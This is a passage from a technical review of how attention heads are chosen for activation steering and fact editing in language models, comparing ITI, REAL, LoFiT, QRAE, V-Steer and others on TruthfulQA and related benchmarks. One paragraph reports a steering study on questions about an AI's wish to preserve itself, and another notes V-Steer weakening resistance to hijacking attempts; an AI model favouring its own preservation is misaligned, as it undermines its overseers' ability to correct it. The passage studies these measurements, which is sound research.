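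Such heads may not be good places to add a difference of means. Suppose a head outputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for truthful answers, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for untruthful ones. A non-linear classifier can separate the two groups perfectly, but both have a mean of (0, 0), so the steering vector is zero. The evidence for REAL's choice of heads therefore has to come from the results of editing them.

### How much better REAL's heads do

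*DEAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rankings on TruthfulQA by editing 48 heads with difference-of-means vectors. The table gives MC1 in percent. The REAL column includes REAL's weighting of edit strength by head.

| Model | Unedited | ITI's heads | REAL's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.46 | 27.42 | 34.27 |
| Llama2-7B | 28.52 | 32.90 | 39.29 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 35.38 | 32.80 | 36.97 |
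| Llama2-13B-Chat | 35.38 | 35.01 | 38.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.56 | 36.71 | 42.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.53 | 30.72 | 45.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.21 | 24.48 | 44.43 |

REAL's heads did better than ITI's on all seven models. The largest gap is on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where REAL's score is 20 points higher than ITI's, or 81.5% in relative terms. Most of that gap exists because the ITI edit lowered the model's score by almost 16 points, while the REAL edit raised it by about 4.

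The apparent 1.6-point gain over the unedited Llama2-7B-Chat may be unreliable. Before editing, this model has the same MC1 as Llama2-13B-Chat and the same MC2 as Llama2-7B (43.40), so at least one of these entries may be a copying error. Such an error would not affect the comparison between the two sets of heads.

The damage is easier to see in the written answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On questions about conspiracies, editing ITI's heads lowered the share of truthful answers from 80% to 48%, while editing REAL's heads raised it to 84%. When asked what Salieri did to Mozart, the ITI-edited model said that Salieri had poisoned Mozart, while the REAL-edited model said that there was no evidence for this. The unedited model often declined to comment, and much of REAL's benefit came from raising the share of informative answers from 28% to 48%. REAL also introduced errors. For example, the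 unedited model correctly said that a balloon crashed at Roswell, but the REAL-edited model said that the debris came from an unidentified flying object.

REAL's advantage depends heavily on how one trains the autoencoders. A contrastive term in the loss rewards the separation of true and false answers. On Llama2-7B, giving that term a weight of 0.001 led to an MC1 of 39.29, but a weight of 0.01 led to 30.48 and a weight of 1 to 28.40. The last two are below the 32.90 from ITI's heads. The number of segments matters just as much:

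| Segments per head output | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.28 | 36.35 |
| 8 | 42.11 | 45.59 |
| 16 | 31.82 | 36.10 |
| no edit | 38.56 | 39.53 |

Of the eight settings in this table, only the default beats the unedited model. The settings affect which heads the edit uses and how strongly it weights them, but not how the steering vectors are built, so a difference of nine or ten points is good evidence that selection matters. The difference also makes the headline results look more fragile. If Zhan and colleagues picked the settings by their benchmark scores, those scores overstate how well the method works. ITI's simple probe had far fewer settings to tune, so it could benefit less from such tuning.

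REAL's scores also vary between experiments. With the full training data, REAL scores 45.59 on Qwen2.5-7B in the main results but 41.86 in a comparison of dataset sizes. That difference of 3.7 points is larger than REAL's gain over the unedited model on three of the seven models. In the dataset-size comparison, halving the training data lowered ITI's score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 8.4 points but REAL's by only 1.4. Both methods use difference-of-means vectors, so REAL's choice and weighting of heads seem less sensitive to a reduction in data.

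### When training supplies the vectors

REAL's heads have a much smaller advantage in multiple-choice scores when the steering vectors come from LoFiT's training. On Llama2-7B-Chat with difference-of-means vectors, switching from ITI's heads to REAL's raised MC1 from 32.80 to 36.97, or by about 34 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. With trained vectors and 32 edited heads, switching from LoFiT's heads to REAL's raised MC1 from 59.56 to 60.90, or by about 11 questions. The gains with trained vectors were similar on LLaMA-7B (1.4 points) and Llama2-7B (1.5 points).

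One explanation is that training can adapt a vector to almost any reasonable head, so the choice matters less. Another is that the second comparison has a stronger baseline, because its heads were chosen by LoFiT's own trained factors, while those in the first were chosen by a linear probe. Distinguishing the two would require training vectors at ITI's heads as well, which the published comparison doesn't include.

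The choice of vector matters more than the choice of heads in these results. Replacing difference-of-means vectors with trained vectors at REAL's heads added nearly 24 points on Llama2-7B-Chat, compared with the 4 points from choosing different heads. Some of those 24 points may not reflect truthfulness, because trained vectors also have more freedom to learn the phrasing patterns in TruthfulQA's answers.

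With trained vectors, a judge model's score for the truthfulness and informativeness of free-form answers rose from 12.68 with LoFiT's heads to 21.44 with REAL's. Two head sets that score almost equally on multiple-choice questions can therefore lead to quite different written answers, so comparisons of head sets should measure both.

### Number of heads and strength

REAL changes two things relative to ITI, namely which heads it edits and how strongly it edits each one. Zhan and colleagues separate them by also running REAL's heads at a fixed strength. For 48 heads on Llama2-7B-Chat, the result is

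| Heads | Strength | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ITI's | fixed | 32.80 |
| REAL's | fixed | 36.88 |
| REAL's | weighted by score | 36.97 |

so 4.08 of the 4.17 points came from choosing different heads, and the weighting added almost nothing. This makes sense if the top 48 heads have similar scores, because their weights are then all close to one.

The sweep over strength divides the gain differently between the choice of heads and the weighting. At a strength of 10, ITI's heads scored 35.15 and REAL's heads 35.27 with fixed strength, so the choice of heads made almost no difference. At a strength of 20, REAL's heads scored 38.14 with fixed strength and 42.84 with weighted strength, so the weighting added 4.7 points. The weighting also makes the total push smaller, but that alone doesn't obviously explain the gain, since fixed strength did worse at 10 than at 20. A comparison of head sets at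 one strength may therefore be a poor guide to how they compare at another.

Editing every head is much worse. When Zhan and colleagues edited all 1,024 heads at fixed strength, MC1 fell to 17.82%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Both rankings gave the same score because the order of the heads doesn't matter when all of them are edited.

This doesn't mean that editing many heads always fails. Li and colleagues, who tuned the strength separately for each variant, raised multiple-choice accuracy almost as much by editing all heads as by editing the top ones. At an unchanged strength, a larger set means a larger total edit. If $K$ heads each get a push of length $\alpha$ in unrelated directions, the combined push has length

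$$\alpha\sqrt{K}.$$

Going from 48 heads to 1,024 multiplies this total by $\sqrt{1024/48} \approx 4.6$, so a strength of 15 would have to drop to about 3.2 to keep the total the same. The low score at fixed strength may therefore come from editing the model too strongly rather than from including the wrong heads.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* for editing only part of a head's output, because the output mixes helpful, irrelevant and harmful features. But finer edits still need a good ranking. Li and colleagues' edit to single coordinates was less effective than their edit to whole heads, and it disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text far more.

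### Why ITI fails on some models

Zhan and colleagues presume that ITI fails on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 because these models use grouped-query attention. In standard multi-head attention, each head compares its own query vector with its own key vectors to set its attention weights, then uses those weights to mix its own value vectors. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads in each layer but four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

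Every head still has its own queries and attention weights. For head $h$ in group $g$, the output is

$$z_i^{h} = \sum_j A_{ij}^{h}\, v_j^{g}.$$

All seven heads in a group mix the same value vectors, so probing may find similar information in several of them and select heads that are nearly duplicates. But each head has its own part of the output matrix, so pushing two such heads in similar directions can affect the model very differently. Sharing value vectors could therefore make probing less reliable for choosing heads, but nobody has shown that this explains ITI's failures.

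The results in the main table don't fit the explanation very well. ITI also lowered MC1 on Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat, which use standard attention. Editing REAL's heads with the same kind of vector improved both Qwen models and Llama 3.1, so grouped-query attention doesn't prevent head edits from working. Whether ITI failed on Llama 3.1 also depends on the measure, because it raised MC2 slightly, from 57.13 to 58.64.

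Whether ITI helped a model depended more closely on the model's unedited score than on its type of attention. ITI raised MC1 on the two models that started below 30% and lowered it on the five that started above 35%. With only seven models, this pattern could be a coincidence. Otherwise, the edit may be too strong for models that already answer fairly well, or the heads a linear probe selects may be less useful in them. Running ITI's heads at several strengths on each model would help distinguish these two explanations.

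### Do the heads work on other questions?

Zhan and colleagues tested whether a set of heads chosen on TruthfulQA also helped on other tasks, without choosing new heads or doing further training. They used 864 questions from MQuAKE, which require the model to combine several facts, and 450 from CLUTRR, which ask for the relationship between two people in a short family story. The table gives the share of answers from Llama2-7B-Chat that exactly matched the reference.

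| Edit | MQuAKE (%) | CLUTRR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20.95 | 38.00 |
| ITI | 30.40 | 47.00 |
| REAL's heads, difference of means | 36.40 | 51.33 |
| LoFiT | 40.52 | 59.78 |
| REAL's heads, trained vectors | 42.20 | 63.00 |

REAL's heads did best with both kinds of vector. But with difference-of-means vectors, ITI's heads already gave most of the improvement. On MQuAKE, ITI's heads added 9.5 points, and switching to REAL's heads added another 6. On CLUTRR, the gains were 9 and 4.3 points.

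ITI's large gain here is odd because ITI appeared to lower the same model's MC1 on TruthfulQA. Part of the gain could come from how the answers are formatted, since exact match gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. Format can clearly matter on this test, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced no valid answers on CLUTRR with or without the edit. Editing the same number of random heads would help show how much of the transfer depends on which heads are chosen.

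On newer models, REAL raised MQuAKE accuracy from 34.14% to 40.86% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34.03% to 43.17% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gain on CLUTRR for Qwen2.5-7B, from 46.22% to 48.89%, is 12 more correct answers out of 450, too few to rule out chance. These runs show that the edit transfers, but they compare REAL only with the unedited model, so they can't show whether REAL's heads transfer better than others.

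### What a fair comparison holds constant

To isolate the effect of the choice of heads, one should give each method the same training examples, kind of steering vector, number of heads and token positions. However, using the same nominal strength for every method can favour whichever method it happens to suit, as the results at strengths of 10 and 20 show. It is fairer to tune the strength separately for each method, with the same number of trials and on questions kept out of the final test. Plotting truthfulness against the shift in the model's predictions on ordinary text would then show whether a method does better only because its edits are gentler.

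Two controls are also worth including. Editing random heads from the same layers shows what an edit of that size does without any ranking, and editing the lowest-ranked components shows whether they are less useful than the top ones. Zhan and colleagues ran the second control on whole layers of Llama2-7B-Chat, using questions about an AI's wish to preserve itself. The unedited model gave the self-preserving answer an average probability of 0.534. Steering against that answer in the five highest-ranked layers lowered the probability to 0.322, but steering in the five lowest-ranked layers lowered it nearly as much, to 0.355. The two sets differed clearly only when the model was steered toward the self-preserving answer, which gave 0.618 for the top layers and 0.490 for the bottom ones.

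Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, come much closer to this design. They cross five ways of choosing heads with three ways of steering. The selection methods are activation patching, attribution patching, zeroing each head, ITI's probe and random choice. For each combination they try 12 sizes of head set and 10 strengths, on three tasks and three models, which makes

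$$5 \times 3 \times 12 \times 10 \times 3 \times 3 = 16{,}200$$

experiments. Every selection method therefore gets the same vectors and the same search over strengths.

Their tasks are making a model refuse requests, reducing its tendency to flatter the user, and making it answer in verse. No single token decides whether an answer is in verse, so they score heads using whole responses. They start with a pair of prompts, such as one that asks for prose about time and one that asks for verse, and record the model's response to each. Then they run the prose prompt with one head's output taken from the verse prompt. The head's score is

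$$\log \pi(\text{verse response}) - \log \pi(\text{prose response}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the patched model gives to the whole response. The gradient version uses attribution patching to estimate the change in this difference. As printed, its formula subtracts the verse activation from the prose activation, the reverse of the order in the usual estimate. Anyone reusing it should check the sign, because the wrong one would put the most harmful heads at the top.

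Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that their causal rankings beat both the probe and random choice when they edit only a small share of the heads, and that attribution patching performs as well as activation patching. This is the most direct evidence so far that gradients can be used to choose good heads for steering. The models have 10.7 to 14 billion parameters, slightly more than those in most of this literature. But each task uses only 50 pairs of prompts, and the large search tests edits on the same prompts used to choose the heads, although separate tests use other datasets.

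The result may also not carry over to factual errors. In Zhang and Wang's tests, attribution patching was much less accurate on factual prompts than on the name task, so choosing heads by gradient could work well for verse or refusal and still work badly for facts. Running the same crossed design on TruthfulQA, with REAL's and LoFiT's rankings included, would test this.

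## Does choosing heads anew for each query improve the edit?

ITI, LoFiT and REAL all select heads before the model receives a user's question. Selecting them for each question could identify a head that matters for only a few questions, which an average over a dataset tends to miss. But gradient saliency needs a target from which to compute the gradient. The natural target is the correct answer, which a labelled dataset provides but which is unknown when someone asks the model a new question.

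### Finding a target without the answer

The simplest substitute target is the model's own top-ranked token, but its gradient identifies the heads that support that answer even when the answer is false. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Turning down the heads that support its top answer would weaken the 40 false answers, but also the 60 true ones. This target therefore helps only if there is another way to tell whether to strengthen or weaken those heads.

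A contrast between two candidate answers, A and B, gets a little further. Take the target $\Delta = \ell_A - \ell_B$, where $\ell$ is a candidate's logit. If B is the true answer, the right target would have been $-\Delta$, and each head's score

$$z\cdot\frac{\partial(-\Delta)}{\partial z} = -\,z\cdot\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial z}$$

changes sign but not size. A ranking by absolute value is therefore the same whichever candidate is true. It finds the heads that decide between the two, and a steering vector built from labelled examples could then supply the direction of the push. The contrast fails if neither candidate is true. In free text, the two most likely first tokens may also be "The" and "It", which don't distinguish any facts. Neither QRAE nor V-Steer, the methods described below, uses such a contrast.

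One can also train a small network to predict every head's score from the model's activations on the question alone. The training set consists of questions with known answers, for which the scores can be computed. For a new question, the scores can't be computed without the answer, so the network's predictions are used instead. The score could be a gradient or another measure.

Finally, one can choose heads without a target. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) describes an edit for models that answer questions about images. At each step of generation, a head qualifies if at least 20% of its attention goes to the image, or at least 20% to the question and answer options. This is easy to compute for any input. However, attention shows only where a head reads from, and the answer may not depend on that head. In Maka and colleagues' translation tests, a head's average attention to the relevant word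 hardly predicted the effect of strengthening that attention.

### How QRAE chooses heads for a query

Query-Routed Activation Editing (QRAE), from Liao and colleagues, uses a trained predictor to correct factual errors. To motivate the method, they cite Causal Head Gating for the claim that different queries take different paths through the model.

The first step is to score the heads on training questions. For each question, they append every truthful and every untruthful reference answer in turn, run the model, and record the head outputs. Each head then has a truthful cluster of outputs and an untruthful one. Its score for that question is

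$$s = \frac{\lVert \mu^{+}-\mu^{-}\rVert^2}{V^{+}+V^{-}+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the means of the two clusters, $V^{+}$ and $V^{-}$ are their variances, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a head outputs a single number, which is 3 or 5 for truthful answers and 0 or 2 for untruthful ones. The means are 4 and 1 and both variances are 1, so the score is 9/2 = 4.5. If the outputs were 1 and 7 for truthful answers and −2 and 4 for untruthful ones, the means would be the same, but the variances would be 9 and the score only 9/18 = 0.5.

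These scores are noisy, because a typical TruthfulQA question has only about three truthful and four untruthful answers. If a head carries no information about truth, both clusters come from one distribution with variance $V$. The expected squared distance between their means is then $V/3 + V/4 \approx 0.58V$, and the measured variances add up to about $1.42V$, so the head would score about 0.4 by chance. This applies to every head on a question, so it doesn't favour any of them, but part of the difference between two heads' scores is due to chance.

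In the second step, Liao and colleagues train an estimator to predict a head's score from its output on the query, minimising the squared error. When a new query arrives, the estimator scores every head, and QRAE edits the 48 with the highest scores. The estimator probably removes some of the noise, because it can't learn random variation unrelated to the query and so should give similar queries similar predictions. QRAE may therefore come closer to choosing heads for a group of similar queries than for a single one, and the evidence that single-query scores are noisy favours choosing for a group.

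Like ITI's probe and REAL's score, the divergence score depends only on the head's output and the answer labels, and is not a gradient of the model's output. QRAE can therefore test whether choosing heads for each query helps, but not whether gradients are a good way to choose them.

The third step adapts the steering vector. A second network takes the usual difference of means $d$ and the head's current output $z$, and returns a calibrated vector $\tilde d$. Its training compares the probability of an answer $a$ to question $q$ under the two vectors:

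$$r(a) = \beta \log \frac{P(a \mid q,\ \text{edit with } \tilde d)}{P(a \mid q,\ \text{edit with } d)}.$$

If the calibrated vector doubles an answer's probability, that answer's reward $r$ is $0.69\beta$, where $\beta$ is a constant. One part of the loss pushes the average reward of truthful answers above that of untruthful ones. Another pushes the best answer's reward above the average for all truthful answers. Training by gradient descent on these probabilities sends gradients back through the model to adjust the vectors, but doesn't use them to choose the heads.

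QRAE also sets the strength of each edit by multiplying the head's predicted score by 20, so a head with a score of 0.9 gets a strength of 18. The method can change the heads, the direction and the strength together for each query, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of choosing the heads.

### How much the routing adds

Liao and colleagues used TruthfulQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to compare ways of choosing heads, with one global vector per head throughout. One comparison method is SADI, which is based on the mean difference between activations for right and wrong answers (Wang, Yang and Peng, 2024, *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*).

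| Heads | Truthful (%) | True\*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 69.5 | 62.0 | 39.1 |
| random | 71.9 | 65.8 | 40.2 |
| SADI's | 73.1 | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| ITI's | 79.8 | 69.0 | 41.1 |
| QRAE's | 82.3 | 74.2 | 46.3 |

Editing random heads, a control that the original ITI experiments lacked, raised True\*Info by 3.8 points, compared with 7 for ITI's heads. Over half of ITI's gain on this model therefore doesn't depend on probe accuracy. Choosing heads by a fifth ranking, based on a "bias" score, lowered True\*Info to 52.2, which is consistent with Zhan and colleagues' warning that editing the wrong heads can severely degrade a model.

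QRAE's heads score 5.2 points higher than ITI's on True\*Info, but only 2.5 points higher on truthfulness alone. Answers with QRAE's heads are also more informative, at about 90% compared with 86% for ITI's (True\*Info divided by the truthfulness score). If ITI's answers had been as informative as QRAE's, ITI would have scored about 72 on True\*Info, so informativeness explains roughly 3 of the 5.2 points.

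The methods in this comparison differ in how they score heads as well as in whether they choose them for each query. ITI's probe concentrates on layers 10 to 18, while the divergence scores spread over the whole network. The divergence score might therefore find better heads even if it were averaged over the training questions to choose a single set of 48. Liao and colleagues don't report that control, which would isolate the benefit of choosing heads for each query. They also don't specify the strengths used in this comparison. If QRAE kept its score-based strengths, some of its advantage could come from how it weights the heads rather than which heads it chooses.

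The gain from routing is much smaller once the vectors also adapt to the query:

| Version of QRAE | Truthful (%) | True\*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 69.5 | 62.0 | 39.1 |
| routing only | 82.3 | 74.2 | 46.3 |
| calibrated vectors only | 89.1 | 83.3 | 61.3 |
| both | 89.6 | 85.1 | 63.3 |

With calibrated vectors, routing adds 1.8 points to True\*Info, 0.5 to truthfulness and 2.0 to MC1 (about 16 of 817 questions). Calibrating the vectors when routing is already in place adds 10.9 points to True\*Info and 17 to MC1.

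Even the 1.8-point difference may not be due to the choice of heads alone. The published ablation doesn't list the heads that the vectors-only version edited. If they were ITI's, 1.8 points is the right figure to compare with the 5.2 points under a global vector. If they were a worse set, routing's advantage over ITI's heads is probably less than 1.8 points. The edit strength may also have differed between the two versions, because the full method derives it from the routing score. A version without routing must either set the strength by another rule or still use the estimator's scores.

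REAL's lead over other fixed head sets in multiple-choice scores likewise shrank once the vectors were trained. Trained vectors can also raise MC1 without any routing. A fixed set of 32 heads with LoFiT's trained vectors reached an MC1 of about 60 on Llama2-7B-Chat, not far from QRAE's 63.3 on a newer model. Liao and colleagues' main comparison includes neither LoFiT nor REAL. Its best baseline scored 50.1, so QRAE's 13.2-point lead may partly reflect the absence of methods that train vectors at selected heads.

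Raising the number of edited heads from 16 to 48 increased QRAE's True\*Info from 77.5 to 85.1 and its MC1 from 51.5 to 63.3. Going from 48 to 96 brought only small further gains. Liao and colleagues take this as evidence that the estimator ranks the most useful heads first. The extra heads also did no harm, so the exact cut-off between 48 and 96 can't matter much with calibrated vectors.

### Transfer to other questions

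If the estimator had learnt a general rule for choosing heads, it should also help on questions from other sources. Liao and colleagues trained QRAE on one dataset and tested it on the others without further tuning. The datasets were TruthfulQA, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and Natural Questions (real Google searches). The table gives the gain in MC1 over the unedited model, in percentage points.

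| Tested on | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on Natural Questions | Trained on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 24.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Natural Questions | 5.2 | 17.2 | 6.7 |
| TriviaQA | 3.7 | 8.8 | 14.5 |

The score improved for every combination of training and test datasets, by an average of 18.6 points when the questions came from the same dataset and 6.4 when they didn't. Liao and colleagues conclude that QRAE doesn't rely on dataset-specific cues, but about two thirds of the same-dataset gain seems to be specific to the dataset, perhaps because calibration fits the vectors to how its answers are phrased. For datasets with only one standard answer per question, GPT-4 wrote extra truthful variants, which could add regularities of their own.

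This test used the routing and the calibrated vectors together, so it can't show which of them transfers. Testing the routing with a global vector would help separate the two, since the learnt vectors seem more likely than the choice of heads to depend on phrasing.

### V-Steer and the model's own top token

V-Steer, from Zeng and colleagues, selects heads separately for each prompt, without any training. It picks those in which the user's instruction contributes more to the model's top-ranked token than the system prompt does. The method is meant to resolve conflicting instructions, not to correct facts.

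The missing label causes little trouble for V-Steer because the position of each message shows which instruction should win. A factual question has no message markers that show which of two beliefs is true. When Zeng and colleagues tried to find the two conflicting passages by clustering the heads' attention patterns, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 34.2% of simple conflicts. Marking the whole system and user messages as the two passages raised this to 82.9%.

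The published ablation compares several sets of heads, including one chosen by gradient. To choose that set, Zeng and colleagues differentiate the log-probability of the top token with respect to each layer's attention output. They then multiply this gradient by each head's contribution from each source token, so the score also includes effects through later layers. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four versions of the benchmark. An output counts as degenerate if it repeats the same five-token sequence more than twice.

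| Heads edited | Follows system prompt (%) | Degenerate outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.9 | – |
| direct logit attribution | 82.0 | 0.02 |
| gradient × activation | 82.4 | 0.02 |
| all | 83.0 | 0.29 |
| random half | 61.6 | 0.35 |
| all except those chosen by direct logit attribution | 9.8 | 0.38 |

Choosing heads by gradient works about as well as choosing them by direct logit attribution, which suggests that the gradient from a single prompt can identify good heads even though single-query scores are noisy. The remaining heads are almost useless for this edit, so the selection does find heads that matter. Editing every head works just as well on the main measure, but choosing heads lowers the rate of degenerate output from 1 in 345 to about 1 in 5,000.

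Zeng and colleagues don't give the sizes of these sets alongside the results, and size could explain part of the contrast. V-Steer edits value vectors, which heads share in models with grouped-query attention. It edits a shared set of values if any head in the group qualifies. In Llama-3.1-8B, four heads share each set. If each head qualified independently with a probability of one half, the chance of editing a given set would be

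$$1 - 0.5^4 \approx 94\%.$$

The unselected heads would then be few, so editing them would have little effect whatever their role. A fairer control would edit equal numbers of selected and unselected heads.

The selection rule also doesn't predict the edit's effect well. By default, V-Steer multiplies the system prompt's value vectors by 3.5 and the user instruction's by 0.25. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the top token's logit from the user's instruction and 0.1 from the system prompt. The edit lowers its direct contribution from 1.1 to 0.6, as intended. If the system prompt contributes 0.5 instead, the head still qualifies, but the edit raises its contribution from 1.5 to 2.0. The edit may still work, because the system prompt's value vectors can raise the competing token's logit even more. Using the difference between the two tokens' logits as the target would capture this.

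V-Steer has side effects when the edit isn't needed. Where the system prompt and the user agreed, the average score fell only from 55.6 to 53.6, but resistance to hijacking attempts dropped by 8.6 points. Applying the default strengths to whole messages lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU from 66.1 to 57.6. Weaker suppression of the user's message reduced that loss to 1.9 points, and the model still followed the system prompt in 60.6% of simple conflicts. Zeng and colleagues do not settle whether the chosen heads form a stable circuit that causes the behaviour.

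### Adapting the edit instead of the heads

Several methods keep the locations fixed and let the query change the direction or strength of the edit, as QSE does with strength. SADI runs the model on right and wrong answers, averages the difference at every coordinate of the head outputs, and keeps the coordinates with the largest differences. Write $M$ for the mask that is 1 at these coordinates and 0 elsewhere. For each query, SADI then applies

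$$z' = z + \delta\,(z\odot M),$$

which multiplies each selected coordinate by $1+\delta$. The mask is the same for every query, but the change depends on the query's own activations.

SADI's edit differs from pushing the activations towards truth. Suppose that, at some coordinate, values for truthful answers are on average 0.3 higher than for false ones. A difference-of-means edit adds a multiple of 0.3 on every query. With $\delta = 1$, SADI moves an activation of 0.5 up to 1.0, but moves one of −0.5 down to −1.0, away from the truthful side. Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that an edit should follow the direction of the input's own meaning.

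An ablation of SADI on Llama2-7B-Chat suggests that both the location and the adaptive change matter. Averaged over five tasks, SADI raised the score by 6.2 points, compared with 2.9 points for the same adaptive change at random coordinates and 1.8 points for a fixed vector at SADI's coordinates. The five tasks include trivia and commonsense questions but not TruthfulQA.

On TruthfulQA with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Liao and colleagues measured a True\*Info score of 75.2 for the complete SADI method and 66.2 for a global vector applied at SADI's locations. SADI therefore gains more from adapting the edit than from its choice of locations. QRAE's routing with a global vector scored slightly lower than the complete SADI method on True\*Info, at 74.2, but higher on MC1, at 46.3 compared with 43.1.

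MC1 can be misleading on its own. Editing hidden states instead of heads with SADI raised Llama2-7B-Chat's MC1 from 33.4 to 67.1 but lowered its True\*Info from 66.5 to 25.4. Editing heads raised both, to 35.9 and 76.6.

Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT) uses several directions for truth. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, compute a difference vector for each training question, group similar vectors into clusters, and train a separate set of probes on each cluster. Each cluster's edit uses its own most accurate heads. During generation, each selected head receives a push of strength

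$$\alpha\,(1 - p + \beta),$$

where $p$ is the probe's estimate that the current activation is truthful, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0$, an activation with $p = 0.9$ gets a push of 1, and one with $p = 0.2$ gets a push of 8.

| Edit to LLaMA-7B | True\*Info (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 23.1 |
| one direction, fixed strength | 27.6 |
| one direction, adaptive strength | 29.7 |
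| several directions, fixed strength | 40.4 |
| several directions, adaptive strength | 42.3 |

Using several directions adds about 13 points, while adapting the strength adds only about 2. The larger gain may not come from direction alone, because the clusters can have different heads. ACT is close to choosing one head set per group of similar questions, but it applies every cluster's edit to every query instead of assigning the query to one cluster. The gain doesn't seem to come from a stronger edit, because ACT shifted the model's predictions slightly less than the single-direction edit did.

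Human evaluators also found that ACT's edit made LLaMA-7B more truthful, but the gain was about ten points smaller than the judge model's scores indicated. The judge model rated 24.0% of answers truthful before the edit and 58.0% after, while human evaluators rated 23.4% and 47.9% truthful. Small differences between methods on judge-based scores therefore deserve caution. ACT also provides some of the few results for larger models. When added to a prompt with solved examples, it raised True\*Info by 7.1 points on LLaMA-7B but only 1.6 on LLaMA-65B.

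*AFTER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a method for models that describe images, adds a correction for each question to a general steering vector. The general vector is the average shift from the model's activations on an image to its activations on an accurate text description of the same image. A single-layer network predicts the correction, which is the difference between the best vector for the current question and the general one. The method edits the 64 heads with the largest vectors.

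On POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects appear in an image, LLaVA-v1.5's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.8% with the general vector and to 85.7% when the correction was added. On two other models, the correction added 0.6 and 1.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the general vector, which doesn't depend on the query.

More recent evidence also favours varying the direction. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses a fixed set of heads by probe accuracy, then groups each head's truthful and untruthful activations into clusters. It pairs each untruthful cluster with a truthful one, and each pair gives a direction. During generation, each head uses the direction that best fits its current activation. Across six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, this improved True\*Info by 9.9% on average over the best method with one direction for all inputs.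 Unlike ACT, IDEEA leaves the set of heads unchanged, so its gain doesn't depend on editing different heads.

### The cost of a new choice for every query

The added computation is a minor obstacle to choosing heads for each query. V-Steer, which calculates its scores from the model's ordinary pass over the prompt, raised the time per generated token from 10.3 to 10.4 milliseconds. ACT, which keeps its heads fixed but runs probes during generation, lengthened a run over TruthfulQA from 18.16 to 18.53 minutes, about 2%. Liao and colleagues report a modest slowdown for QRAE, which was faster than ACT and SADI in their measurements. Gradient scores would need a backward pass over the prompt, usually about twice the work of the forward pass, plus memory for the intermediate activations. The backward pass runs only once per query, so for a long answer it adds little computation compared with generating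 the text.

The need for labels is a more serious drawback for factual questions. QRAE needs training questions that each have several true and false answers, and its calibrated vectors also need a best answer. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use on questions whose answers nobody can verify. Choosing a fixed head set also requires labels, but errors in them can average out, whereas an estimator has to learn how the scores vary from query to query.

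With calibrated vectors, QRAE gains at most a couple of points from choosing heads for each query, so a fixed set of heads with adaptive vectors looks like the better starting point for correcting facts. The case for choosing heads per prompt is stronger with V-Steer, because the right heads depend on which instruction the model is about to follow and the method needs no training.

A fixed edit with constant vectors is also easier to check, because one can test a single modified model on unrelated tasks. Choosing 48 of 1,024 heads separately for each query produces a different edit each time, and a harmful combination of heads may appear only on an untested query.

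## Does finding the responsible heads show where to change a stored fact?

Activation edits leave a false claim stored in the weights and counteract it every time the model runs, whereas knowledge editing tries to replace it once by changing the weights. Knowledge editing therefore requires choosing which weights to change. The usual approach, locate-then-edit, assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. If so, a good method for finding the responsible components would also be a good method for choosing what to edit. The main test of this assumption concerns MLP layers, but choosing heads by their estimated causal effect relies on it too.

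### The case for locating first

ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by editing one MLP matrix, came out of this approach. Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered as much as 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject, and that attention in later layers copies it to the position where the model predicts the next word.

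"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tested ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and edits in the middle layers generalised best to new wordings, roughly as the causal tracing results had suggested. The paper also found causal tracing more informative than integrated gradients for locating facts, which somewhat weakens the case for using gradients here.

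### Tracing says little about where to edit a given fact

Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing results agreed when averaged over many facts. The averages could match even if tracing didn't help predict where to edit any particular fact. So in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

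For each fact and layer, they restored the clean MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

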